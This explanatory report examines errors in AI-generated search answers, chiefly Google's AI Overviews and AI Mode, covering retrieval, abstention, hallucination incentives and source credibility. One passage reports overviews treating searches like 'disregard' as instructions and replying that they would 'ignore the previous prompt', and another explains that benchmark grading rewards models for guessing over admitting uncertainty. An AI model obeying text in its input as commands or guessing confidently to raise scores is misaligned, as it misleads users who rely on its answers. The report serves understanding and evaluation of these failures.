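# Errors in AI-Generated Search Answers: Their Kinds, Causes, Detection and Trend

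## How AI answer features work and what counts as an error

An AI answer feature is a public product in which a language model writes a prose reply to a question, usually based on web pages that the product has just retrieved and links to. Google's search engine has two. AI Overviews are summaries that appear on the ordinary results page without the user asking for them, and AI Mode is a separate, conversational search that the user chooses to enter. OpenAI's ChatGPT search, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity are similar products. A traditional search engine lists pages and leaves the reader to open them, compare them and judge which to believe. An answer feature does most of this before the reader sees anything, so it can err by relying on a bad page or by writing a bad sentence, and both errors are hard to spot in a fluent paragraph.

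### Products, users and models

In *I/O 2026*, the text of a speech he gave that May, Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode, then about a year old, had more than 1 billion. The Gemini app, Google's chat assistant, had over 900 million. These are Google's own counts of people, not answers. Since AI Overviews appear unasked, a person is presumably counted as a user just for making a search that triggers one.

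The models behind these products change quickly. On November 12, 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default for everyone in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which paying subscribers can select in AI Mode as an alternative to Hydrogen. The previous subscriber-only model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had arrived only in early November, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*. Two people who ask Google the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different models, and a test of "Google's AI" from even two months ago may have used a model that most users no longer get.

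### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. The information the model retains from training is its model memory. This memory holds a great deal of accurate information, but it does not store that information as statements with dates and sources, and it does not update when the world changes.

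Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies fresh text. The product fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the model's input, and the model writes its answer with those documents in front of it. If *q* stands for the question, *d* for the retrieved passages and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*, *d*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*, *d*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *d*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *d*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

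where the upright bar means "given". Retrieved text sits to the right of the bar. Model memory sits in P itself, in the numbers that training fixed. So retrieval changes what the model works from, but it does not switch the memory off.

Suppose the label on a weedkiller used to give 24 hours as the time to keep pets off the lawn, and now gives 48. Without retrieval, a model trained mostly on older pages might assign "24" a probability of 70% as the next token and "48" only 20%. With the current label in its input, the probability of "48" might rise to 97%. These percentages are invented, but the direction is what one would expect. The model could still produce the old figure, though this is now unlikely, and nothing in the sentence would show whether the number came from the label or from the model's training.

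### One question through the pipeline

Google describes its version of this process in two guides for website owners. Google (2026) announced the fuller one, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, in May; the other is *AI features and your website*. The guides explain retrieval and the splitting of questions fairly clearly. They give Google's aims in deciding when to answer and which links to show, but not its methods. They say little about how Google selects passages and do not describe its safety rules for answers. One question from the fuller guide, how to fix a lawn full of weeds, is ordinary enough to follow through the whole process, with some guesswork at the stages Google doesn't explain.

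In AI Mode, the user has already asked for an AI answer, but on the ordinary results page the software must first determine whether to produce one. Google shows an AI Overview there only when its systems determine that the overview would be "additive to classic Search", and it notes that overviews often do not appear. The share of searches that show one is the trigger rate. Google presents the decision to show an overview as a test of usefulness. A summary can look very useful even when the available evidence is poor, and Google does not specify in its guides how much the quality of the evidence affects the decision.

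The model then splits the question into several searches that run at the same time, a technique called query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google suggests that the model might run one search for the best herbicides, another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals and a third for ways to prevent them. These searches are sensible, but none covers the type of grass, the season or whether a dog uses the garden, so a page about any of these may never come up. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) quotes Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, as saying that Hydrogen's reasoning "supercharges" fan-out and leads to a broader range of links.

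Splitting a question into separate searches can also lose the connection between its requirements. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who can now ask, in a single question, for a laptop that is light, has excellent battery life and can handle video editing. Separate searches on the three requirements could easily return three different laptops, each good at one thing. The shopper needs one laptop that meets all three, so a later step has to combine the requirements again.

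The searches then go to the same index that serves ordinary results. Google uses its core ranking systems to fetch "relevant, up-to-date web pages" and separate systems to block spam. A page can appear in an answer only if Google has indexed it and may show it with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. The fuller guide also requires the site to be included in generative AI features in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, a condition the other guide omits. A good page may therefore be missing because its publisher chose to exclude it. Blogs, videos, forum discussions and product listings are all eligible. Ranking sorts this material by relevance and signs of quality but does not check each sentence for accuracy.

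Whole pages are long, and only parts of them are relevant to the question. According to the guide, Google's systems "review the specific information" in the retrieved pages and can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. The guide does not explain how many pages are used, how long the extracts are, or what happens when two pages disagree. Selecting extracts can introduce errors. For example, a gardening article may recommend a herbicide in its second paragraph and warn in its ninth that the product kills certain lawn grasses. If only the second paragraph reaches the model, the answer can reproduce it perfectly and still omit the warning, so a reader who follows it could kill their lawn.

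The model writes its answer from the question, the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. Web pages contribute to both the passages and the training, since Google uses publicly accessible content to train its search models and to ground their responses. A mistake repeated on many websites can therefore reach an answer through both, in which case the agreement between them does not independently confirm the claim.

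AI answers display links beside the text, which Google describes as links to pages that support the information in the response. Google also explains that its models identify more supporting pages while a response is being generated, so at least some links may lead to pages that the system matched to the answer rather than pages the model took it from. A matched page may fully support a sentence, but it is weaker evidence of where the sentence came from. Google has been changing how it displays links. *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources for both AI Mode and AI Overviews in October.

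A developer can apply safety rules by training the model to refuse some requests, blocking an answer before the model starts, or filtering the finished text. For the lawn question, the rules would probably add little, perhaps a line about gloves and pets, but a question about an overdose calls for much stricter handling.

Finally, the product displays the result, and the format can affect what the answer includes. Sood reports that Hydrogen lets Google present information as images, comparison tables, organized summaries and interactive tools instead of long blocks of text. A table of weedkillers is quicker to use than four paragraphs, but its cells have little room for qualifications such as "except on newly sown grass".

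This sequence is simplified. The stages overlap, and Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so their responses and links will vary. Competing products also differ in their indexes, models and rules, but any product that answers from retrieved pages has to perform most of these steps.

### Four qualities of an answer

What counts as an error depends on which of at least four standards one uses to judge the answer. The first two apply to each claim, meaning a single factual statement from the answer that someone can check on its own.

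- A claim is **correct** if it is true of the world, whatever the cited pages contain.
- A claim is **supported** if a page that the answer cites states it or clearly implies it, whether or not it is true. Many studies use the word "grounded" for this.
- An answer is **complete** if it covers what was asked, together with the conditions and exceptions that a person would need in order to use it.
- An answer is **safe** if acting on it would not expose the reader or anyone else to serious avoidable harm.

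People often treat the first two as the same because they coincide in a good answer. The imaginary weedkiller shows how they can differ. Its current label requires keeping pets off the lawn for 48 hours.

| | Supported by the cited page | Not supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The answer gives 48 hours and cites the current label. | The answer gives 48 hours and cites a product review that never mentions pets. |
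| **Incorrect** | The answer gives 24 hours and cites an old copy of the label, which gives 24. | The answer gives 24 hours and cites the current label, which gives 48. |

The true but unsupported answer could have come from the model's memory or from a page that the system retrieved but did not link. The reader has the right number but cannot confirm it by following the link, and will see no warning when the model's memory is out of date.

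The false but supported answer is the harder case. From the reader's side, the product is responsible for the error because it chose that page out of everything in the index and presented its content as the answer. At the writing stage, though, the model worked as RAG intends by repeating its source faithfully, and it is fair to blame whoever left the old label online. Published error rates for the same product can differ so much partly because some evaluators check only whether answers match their links, which misses this kind of error, while others check only the facts and miss answers that are true but unsupported.

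The word "hallucination" is ambiguous in the same way. It means model output presented as fact without basis, but some researchers take the basis to be the world and others the retrieved sources. The old-label answer contains no hallucination under the source-based definition.

Completeness and safety are distinct from the other two. An answer can recommend a herbicide in true, well-cited sentences but omit that it kills the reader's type of grass. An answer that tells owners to keep the dog indoors for five days is wrong but safe. A system can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that the evidence is insufficient. A product could bring its count of false claims close to zero by abstaining constantly, but it would be useless. Abstaining is a failure of completeness when good evidence exists, though it may be the best response when there is none.

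Not everything that AI answer features write can be judged correct or incorrect. The best herbicide for lawns, for example, depends partly on the user's priorities, so a grader can check the facts behind a recommendation more easily than the recommendation itself.

### Which stage produces which error

Readers cannot tell from a wrong sentence alone what caused it. The answer "24 hours" could appear because the search retrieved the old label, because the extract came from a paragraph about children rather than pets, or because the model used a figure from its training even though the right one was in its input. Each fault needs a different fix, and a better writing model would do little about an index full of old labels. In 2024, Google attributed the early mistakes in AI Overviews to several causes, including misread questions and a shortage of good pages. The table lists the typical failure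 at each stage and the quality it most often damages.

| Stage | Typical error | Quality at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to answer | An answer appears where good evidence is lacking, or none appears where the web has a good one | Correct, complete |
| Splitting the question | The searches miss a condition or take over a false assumption | Complete, correct |
| Retrieving pages | Outdated, joking or planted pages come up | Correct |
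| Selecting passages | The advice goes in and its exception stays out | Complete |
| Writing | The model alters a figure, blends two cases or adds a detail from memory | Supported, correct |
| Attaching links | The linked page does not contain the claim | Supported |
| Applying safety rules | Dangerous advice gets through, or the rules block harmless information | Safe, complete |
| Displaying | A short summary or table cell drops a warning | Complete, safe |

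## Deciding whether to answer, and reading the question

On an ordinary results page, showing an AI answer at all can be a mistake. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives usefulness and "high confidence in the quality of the responses" as conditions for showing an AI Overview. Google also tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and warns that they may not appear for breaking news. It has worked to limit them on data voids, which are questions on which the web has little or no serious material. AI Mode answers far more questions, but it was also designed to show a list of links instead when confidence is low.

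User behavior also affects the decision. Robby Stein of Google Search told CNN that the system tries an overview on a certain kind of question and stops showing it if people don't engage with it, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. This should remove answers that nobody wants, but it is less likely to remove wrong answers, because readers who find them convincing may engage with them just as readily.

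### How often an answer appears

Google does not publish its thresholds for showing an AI Overview, so outsiders have to infer them from how often overviews appear. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September and got an overview for 96.4%.

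| Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% |
| Trending, not phrased as a question | 9.5% |
| Trending, phrased as a question | 64.7% |
| Trending, opening with "how" | 84.3% |
| Trending, opening with "who" | 47.9% |
| Trending, about politics | 7.5% |
| Trending, about health | 26.6% |
| Long health questions (Agnoli and colleagues) | 96.4% |

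Differences in phrasing and length probably explain most of the gap between the two health figures. Trending searches are usually a few words long, whereas Agnoli and colleagues submitted questions word for word from a benchmark of realistic health conversations, with a median length of 31 words. Longer searches generally have a higher trigger rate, even without a question word. Among searches that Xu and colleagues did not class as questions, the rate was 9.9% for single words and 38.7% for six words or more, although two-word searches had the lowest rate, 3.4%. Google may also have changed its trigger between April and September. Neither team sent the same question in a short and a long form, which would have separated the two explanations.

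The 13.7% also can't be taken as the rate for Google searches in general, because just over half of the trending searches were about sport, where overviews were fairly rare (9.8%). Someone who usually types whole questions will see far more overviews. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, said in a podcast transcribed by Search Engine Journal that the average query is getting longer as people discover that search can handle complex questions. If so, more searches will trigger an overview even if Google doesn't change its thresholds.

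The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects, but health is also sensitive, and its rate was about twice the average. Google's handling of current events is also uneven. The rate rose to 32.1% on April 2, the day the Artemis II moon mission launched. Many of that day's searches may have asked for settled facts, such as the names of the crew, which would make the rise less worrying.

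Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that Google's overviews are better on topics where its caution makes them rare. Across 19 topics, the trigger rate had no statistically significant relation to the share of claims that the cited pages supported (correlation 0.31, p = 0.19). The test is weak because some topics produced only a handful of overviews, and it cannot show how bad the withheld answers would have been.

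### Ways to misread a question

Some questions contain a mistake. One example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?", comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which tests when models with a search tool answer and when they abstain. The right response is that tigers give birth to live cubs. A model that accepts the premise will search for tiger eggs, and the results are unlikely to include a page saying that tigers don't lay eggs. On questions with false premises, the nine models in the main test withheld a direct answer about 61% of the time when they could search. Otherwise, they mostly went along with the mistake.

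A question's premise can bias the answer without being false. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", because its systems are designed to respond to what the person is looking for. Every sentence in both answers could be true and well supported, but each answer alone would be incomplete for someone deciding whether to buy an iguana.

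The models did far worse on ambiguous questions. Better retrieval doesn't help a system asked for the capital of Georgia, because it can find reliable pages for both Atlanta and Tbilisi. Xie and colleagues found that models with search withheld a direct answer on only 22% of questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. Personal names can be ambiguous too. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which sport Mia plays, where one retrieved passage describes a basketball player from New York and another a volleyball player from California. AI Mode can ask which Mia the user means, but an AI Overview has only one attempt, so it would do best to describe both.

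AI search can also misread follow-up questions, whose meaning may depend on earlier ones. If a user asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs and then asks which lives longer, it should interpret the second question as still being about cats and dogs. Google acknowledges that AI Mode sometimes loses context over several follow-ups, and sometimes applies earlier context to a question that the user meant to be separate.

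Typing errors and gibberish also get answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, showed in October that a random string matching no web page could still produce an overview. Google responded that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and offered help. That response was reasonable, though Google had said it was limiting overviews for nonsensical searches. A made-up phrase that looks meaningful is riskier, since a model can explain it fluently.

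In 2026, Google's AI Overviews misread some search terms as instructions. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that a search for "disregard" on May 22 produced the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh" instead of a definition. "Ignore", "remember", "forget", "start" and "finished" caused similar trouble, and adding the word "definition" did not seem to help. The dictionary entry was still on the page, but MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) noted that the overview and a large block of white space pushed it out of view. Google said that overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix.

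Three weeks later, Google's AI Overviews misread searches for affectionate phrases. A user who looked up "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, got the reply "the feeling is mutual". In *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) reports getting similar replies, along with some sensible explanations of the phrases. He also tried the phrases on the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots, which answered less warmly than the search page.

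Google has not explained the cause in detail, but the model probably took the search for a message addressed to it. A conventional search engine treats "disregard" as a string to match against pages. A language model receives the product's instructions, the search and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and it has been trained in conversation to respond to what a user types. The single word "disregard" does not show that the user wants to look it up. These cases did little harm, but the decision to generate an answer was as much at fault as the misreading, because a dictionary box would have served users better.

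### Why models guess

Even when a model reads the question properly, it may answer without a good basis. Common Sense Media, a US organization that reviews technology for families, found that Google's two AI features presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* also reports that the features answered the same question differently from one search to the next. Changing answers can be a sign of guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

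Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, so it has little to go on if the date appeared once or never in its training text. They show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Retrieval eases this problem when the system finds a page with the right date.

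The second part of the argument concerns what happens afterwards, when developers refine the model and measure it on benchmarks. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

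*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Ordinary grading gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, which is equivalent to *t* = 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score (0.01) than "I don't know" (0). Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave only partial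 credit for admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, shows that models with similar accuracy scores can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model still ranks higher on accuracy. The table applies the penalty formula to the same results.

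| Points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (*t* = 0) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answer costs 1 (*t* = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong answer costs 3 (*t* = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

A model that always abstained would have outscored both under either penalty. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty for wrong answers. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in the instructions. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because an additional hallucination test would have little influence beside them.

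Even with search, a model graded only on correct answers still does better to guess when it finds no reliable answer. It is harder to tell how strongly this incentive shapes a finished product, because the algebra shows which behavior scores best on a test but not how closely developers train their models to the test. Google, for example, says it rewards its AI Mode model for statements that are likely to be accurate and supported by its inputs, which is a different target from a benchmark score. The theory is also little help with ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle a case in which the user meant landlines and the model answered about cellphones.

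### When the retrieved pages lack the answer

Joren and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, examined what models do when retrieval doesn't find enough information. They called the retrieved text sufficient if it contained enough to construct a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so the old weedkiller label would count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the texts as sufficient or insufficient, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The team then tested several models on about 1,450 questions from three collections. In one collection, the text was insufficient for more than half of the questions.

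Retrieval increased the number of correct answers but made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieved text, but on only 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decline is desirable, since a model that has the right page should answer. But many of the new answers were wrong, and when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that simply having some text makes a model more confident.

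In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that models could not tell them apart by style. Allowing the models to search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones by six or seven points, to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average decline is about 2.5 points, so the harm from search looks modest for most of the models. Their failure to recognize about half of the unanswerable questions, with or without search, is more striking.

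One reason that searching makes a model less likely to abstain may be that web pages mostly record what people know, and few are written to report that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Six models abstained correctly at least 89% of the time when all the documents contained such a sign, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. The documents may not account for the whole difference, because questions that retrieve only negative evidence may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable. Adding ten artificial pages of negative evidence for each question raised correct abstention by just 3.6 points, perhaps partly because the search ranked those pages poorly.

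More searching did not fix the problem. When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini up to 19 rounds of search, its accuracy on answerable questions leveled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. GPT-4o-mini also became more likely to attempt an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, which is a concern for any product built around follow-up questions.

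The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Google's search features now run on much newer ones, so the studies' exact rates should not be applied to today's products. But newer models will also encounter the web's shortage of pages that mark a question as unanswerable.

### What withholding an answer costs

Showing an answer only when the retrieved pages contain it would prevent some errors but also discard correct answers. Joren and colleagues call this approach heavy-handed, because the models they tested were right on 35% to 62% of questions even when the retrieved text was insufficient. Sometimes the missing fact was in the model's memory, or the passages held a useful fragment. Other times the model was right by luck, as on yes-or-no questions.

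Losing some of these answers would matter little, because the retrieved text by definition does not fully establish them, and a reader who follows the links may be unable to confirm them. If the model answers every such question, even a 62% success rate falls short of the 75% bar in the example above. A rule that separates the answers likely to be correct from the rest would do better than one that treats them all alike.

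Joren and colleagues built a system that abstains when the predicted risk of a wrong answer passes a chosen limit. A simple statistical model predicts that risk from the AI model's own estimate of its chance of being right and a judgment of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models still answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%, though on some collections the sufficiency judgment added nothing to the model's self-estimate. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" was less successful, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

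A simpler method is to tell the model that it may abstain. Xie and colleagues tried this on six models with search, and also tried adding examples of good abstentions to the instructions. The examples worked best, raising correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowering accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. The gain was much larger than the loss, but half of the test questions were unanswerable, and real searches surely contain fewer. If a correct abstention counts the same as a correct answer, adding the examples improves the overall score only when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable, since 13.2 points gained on 12% of questions roughly balance 1.8 points lost on the other 88%. That threshold would be lower if a wrong answer counted as worse than a missing one. People outside the search companies can't easily tell what share of real searches is unanswerable,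 and Xie and colleagues drew their questions from existing benchmarks, not search logs.

Withholding an answer also does less harm in some products than in others. A chatbot that abstains may leave the user with very little, but a Google user who sees no overview still has the ordinary list of results. This is a reason to set a higher bar for AI Overviews than for AI Mode, which is consistent with Google's stated policy. It is also a reason to vary the bar with the harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues think a penalty matched to real-world harm would be ideal but impractical for a benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem and the user. This is easier for a search engine, which can at least distinguish a question about a drug dose from one about a film's release date. Withholding by broad topic, as Google appears to do with politics, is cruder because it loses plain factual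 answers, such as the date of an election, along with the doubtful ones.

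## Finding and choosing sources

Once the model has turned a question into searches, the search system has to find pages and choose among them. If it chooses a page that is wrong, the answer can be wrong even if the model copies the page perfectly, as with the old weedkiller label. Google's most famous AI mistakes were mainly of this type.

### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google announced it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of bizarre answers. One overview treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question about diet, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google explained what had gone wrong in a blog post.

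Practically nobody had searched for the rocks question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web page discussed it seriously, so it was a data void. A maker of geological software had republished satire on the subject on its website, and the overview linked to that page and followed it faithfully. Republication probably made matters worse, because a joke about eating rocks looks more like expert advice on a geology company's site than on a humor site. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Google noted that forums are often a good source of first-hand experience, but they also contain sarcasm and trolling.

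Google also stated that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way that other language model products might. It attributed their errors mainly to misread questions, misread nuances of language on the web, and a shortage of good information. Under the source-based definition, the rocks answer was false but not a hallucination. Google also conceded that overviews had misinterpreted the language of web pages in a small number of cases, and later tests have found many claims that the cited pages do not contain.

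Some of the screenshots were fakes. According to Google, overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression never appeared, so a collection of viral images cannot show how often the product failed. Google's published figures cannot show this either. Google said its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already showed above some results, but it did not publish the accuracy rate. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with an overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material, not ordinary factual mistakes.

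Google made more than a dozen technical changes. Some kept overviews from appearing, by detecting nonsensical questions better and tightening limits on health searches and on searches where overviews had not been helpful. Others changed the sources, by limiting satire and using fewer forum posts and other user-generated content where it might mislead. These measures address the right causes, but they depend on software recognizing jokes and bad forum posts, which it had recently failed to do.

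### How retrieval goes wrong

A retrieval system can't rescue an answer when no good page exists, a situation called a data void. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) gives an idea of how common data voids are. Google used to place a warning banner above some low-quality results, and in two rounds of searches the banner appeared on 0.021% and 0.015% of results pages. A statistical model that predicted where a banner belonged picked out roughly 1.2% and 0.4% of pages. Google had put its banner on fewer than 3% of these, and in a third round it showed no such banners. Data voids therefore seem to be rare, at least among the searches tested, but Google's warnings missed nearly all of them.

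In other cases a good page exists, but the system does not retrieve it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that trivial edits to a search can change the sources. The study edited 200 searches, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark, and compared the source lists on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical) that gives more weight to the top of each list. Running exactly the same search twice gave AI Overviews a score of 0.69, which fell to 0.49 with the edits. Ordinary results were steadier, with their score falling from 0.86 to 0.74. The wording of the overviews also tended to change more when their sources changed more, so a trivial edit can affect whether a reader gets an answer based on the better page.

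Publishers themselves keep other good pages out of AI answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, which is how a site stops Google from using its content to train Gemini models or ground their answers. Google says this setting does not affect AI Overviews, but sites that block it were also less likely to appear in overviews than in ordinary results, even after the researchers allowed for each site's popularity and subject. The reason is unclear, and the blocking sites may differ from others in some way the analysis did not capture.

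A page can also be accurate when it is written but wrong by the time the system retrieves it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report from April 2026, describes how Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst, saw a news story in late 2025 about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He had not known Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview said there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

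The report does not identify the cause, but stale information is the most likely one. Almost everything written about Hogan describes a living man, and what the model learned in training would have the same bias. The pages it retrieved may not have mentioned his death, and its answer seems to have wrongly turned that absence into the claim that "there are no credible reports" of it. Google appears to hold back overviews while a story is developing. Grossman and colleagues got one for only 4.8% of searches on topics that had started trending within the previous five days, and for 12.7% of those on older trends. But such a filter may treat a question about a celebrity's date of death as a request for a settled fact.

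Jokes remained a problem long after the 2024 changes. In December 2025, a few hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to fight, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner and got an overview that named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that Paul had won. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that one joke can determine an answer even when the other sources are ordinary. Satire is often written in a serious style, and the main clue that it is a joke may be the account's name or the replies, which a short extract can easily leave out.

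Finally, an AI search tool can choose a poor page over a good one. Bob Marley's house in Kingston opened as a museum on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported it the next day. According to The Star, an AI Overview gave the year as 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page with photos from a visit by Marley's daughter and no opening date, one was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The newspaper report would have settled the matter, but a decades-old article may be hard to find online, and all three weaker pages were highly relevant to "Bob Marley museum". Some people also write pages specifically to get them chosen over others.

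Oumi, an AI startup that tested overviews for the newspaper, found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in overviews. Overviews cited Facebook in 7% of inaccurate answers and 5% of accurate ones. This is only weak evidence against Facebook, because when serious sites do not cover a question, an overview is more likely both to draw on social media and to be wrong.

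### Whether the sources are better than ordinary results

Anecdotes cannot show whether AI Overviews use worse pages than the ranked search results below them. Three teams have compared the two systematically, but their conclusions appear to conflict.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 11,372 searches in seven countries in 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, they found that overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than the first page of ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, using a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000 on this scale, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, and links on the full first page averaged 0.611. Agnoli and colleagues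 looked only at health and found the overviews' sources slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria.

Much of the conflict comes from what each team counted as an ordinary result. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per results page, far more than the traditional ten. Half of those links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, compared with only 14.2% of the overviews' citations. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counted only the nine or ten main results on each page and found a much smaller gap. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of those results and 8.5% of the overviews' citations. It is easier for overviews to outperform a page full of social media posts, and the advantage that Xu and colleagues found disappears when they compare overviews with only the highest-ranked links.

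| Ordinary results included | Average score, ordinary results | Average score, AI Overview citations |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three links | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five links | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten links | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Full first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The gaps are small in every row except the last. The overviews' score varies a little between rows because each row covers only searches with at least one scored link on both sides. The last row also differs slightly from the figures above because every search counts equally here, however many links it has.

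The right comparison depends on what the reader would otherwise have done. An overview's sources are slightly less credible than the top three results but better than the videos and social media posts a reader might have scrolled through instead. People tend to concentrate on the top few results, so the upper rows are probably closer to the choice most of them face.

The health study fits this pattern. It compared the pages cited in overviews with the top five results, and it left out videos and most forum threads from both groups, so citing fewer of them could not improve the overviews' scores. Agnoli and colleagues also scored individual pages instead of whole websites, using two established checklists for medical information. On average, 59% of the pages cited in overviews came from a recognized institution or named a qualified author or reviewer, compared with 64% of the top five results.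 Funding and other interests were disclosed on 32% and 35% of pages, respectively. The overviews' pages were also one or two percentage points behind on showing a date and giving references. There was no significant difference on the other two criteria.

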